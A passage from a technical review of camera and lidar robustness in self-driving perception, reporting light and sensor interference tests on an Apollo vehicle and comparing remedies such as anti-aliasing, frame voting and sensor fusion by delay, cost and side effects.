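Light that disturbed the camera and lidar at once was especially harmful. In tests with a real Apollo vehicle and cardboard boxes in place of other road users, a strong lamp reproduced 92% of the selected violations from the simulator. Turning the lidar reproduced 82%, and partly covering the camera lens reproduced 60%. The tests used only cases already known to be dangerous, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving.

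Tian, Ding and colleagues also found fewer violations with an ageing lidar than with outside interference, and suggest that the system can adapt as the sensor slowly declines. Their test can't support that explanation, because they injected the damage into a single short scenario rather than letting it develop over months. There may have been fewer violations because the simulated damage was milder than the interference.

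### Comparing the remedies

Rescue helps when the detector misses a car for one frame, and anti-aliasing helps when the car's score rises and falls as it drifts across the sampling grid. Neither helps for long when dusk lowers the score below the threshold and keeps it there. The engineer then has to improve the detector's performance in low light or add a sensor that does not depend on daylight.

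| Remedy | Added delay | Computing cost | Errors it can remove | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered pictures | None | More training | Errors in conditions similar to the altered pictures | Accuracy in familiar conditions |
| Anti-aliasing | No waiting for other frames | About 20% more training; extra blurring in every frame | Label changes caused by small shifts and changes in scale | Detection of fine detail, if the blur is too strong |
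| Adapters | Varies with β | An extra network in every frame | Noise and brief damage to the picture | Depth accuracy; quality on long, very noisy videos |
| Five-frame vote | Two frames for a real change | Almost none | Up to two wrong labels in any five frames | Response to real changes |
| Flicker rescue | None for new objects; up to two frames for vanished ones | 3.9 ms more per frame in *Albireo* | Gaps of one or two frames | False boxes after an object has left |
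| 16 input frames | Not measured | No extra time for the transformer; about 10 ms for the convolutional network | Some failures of the convolutional network in changed conditions | Success in familiar conditions |
| Camera and lidar | Not measured | A second sensor and its processing | Camera errors that leave the lidar unaffected | Sensitivity to lidar faults |
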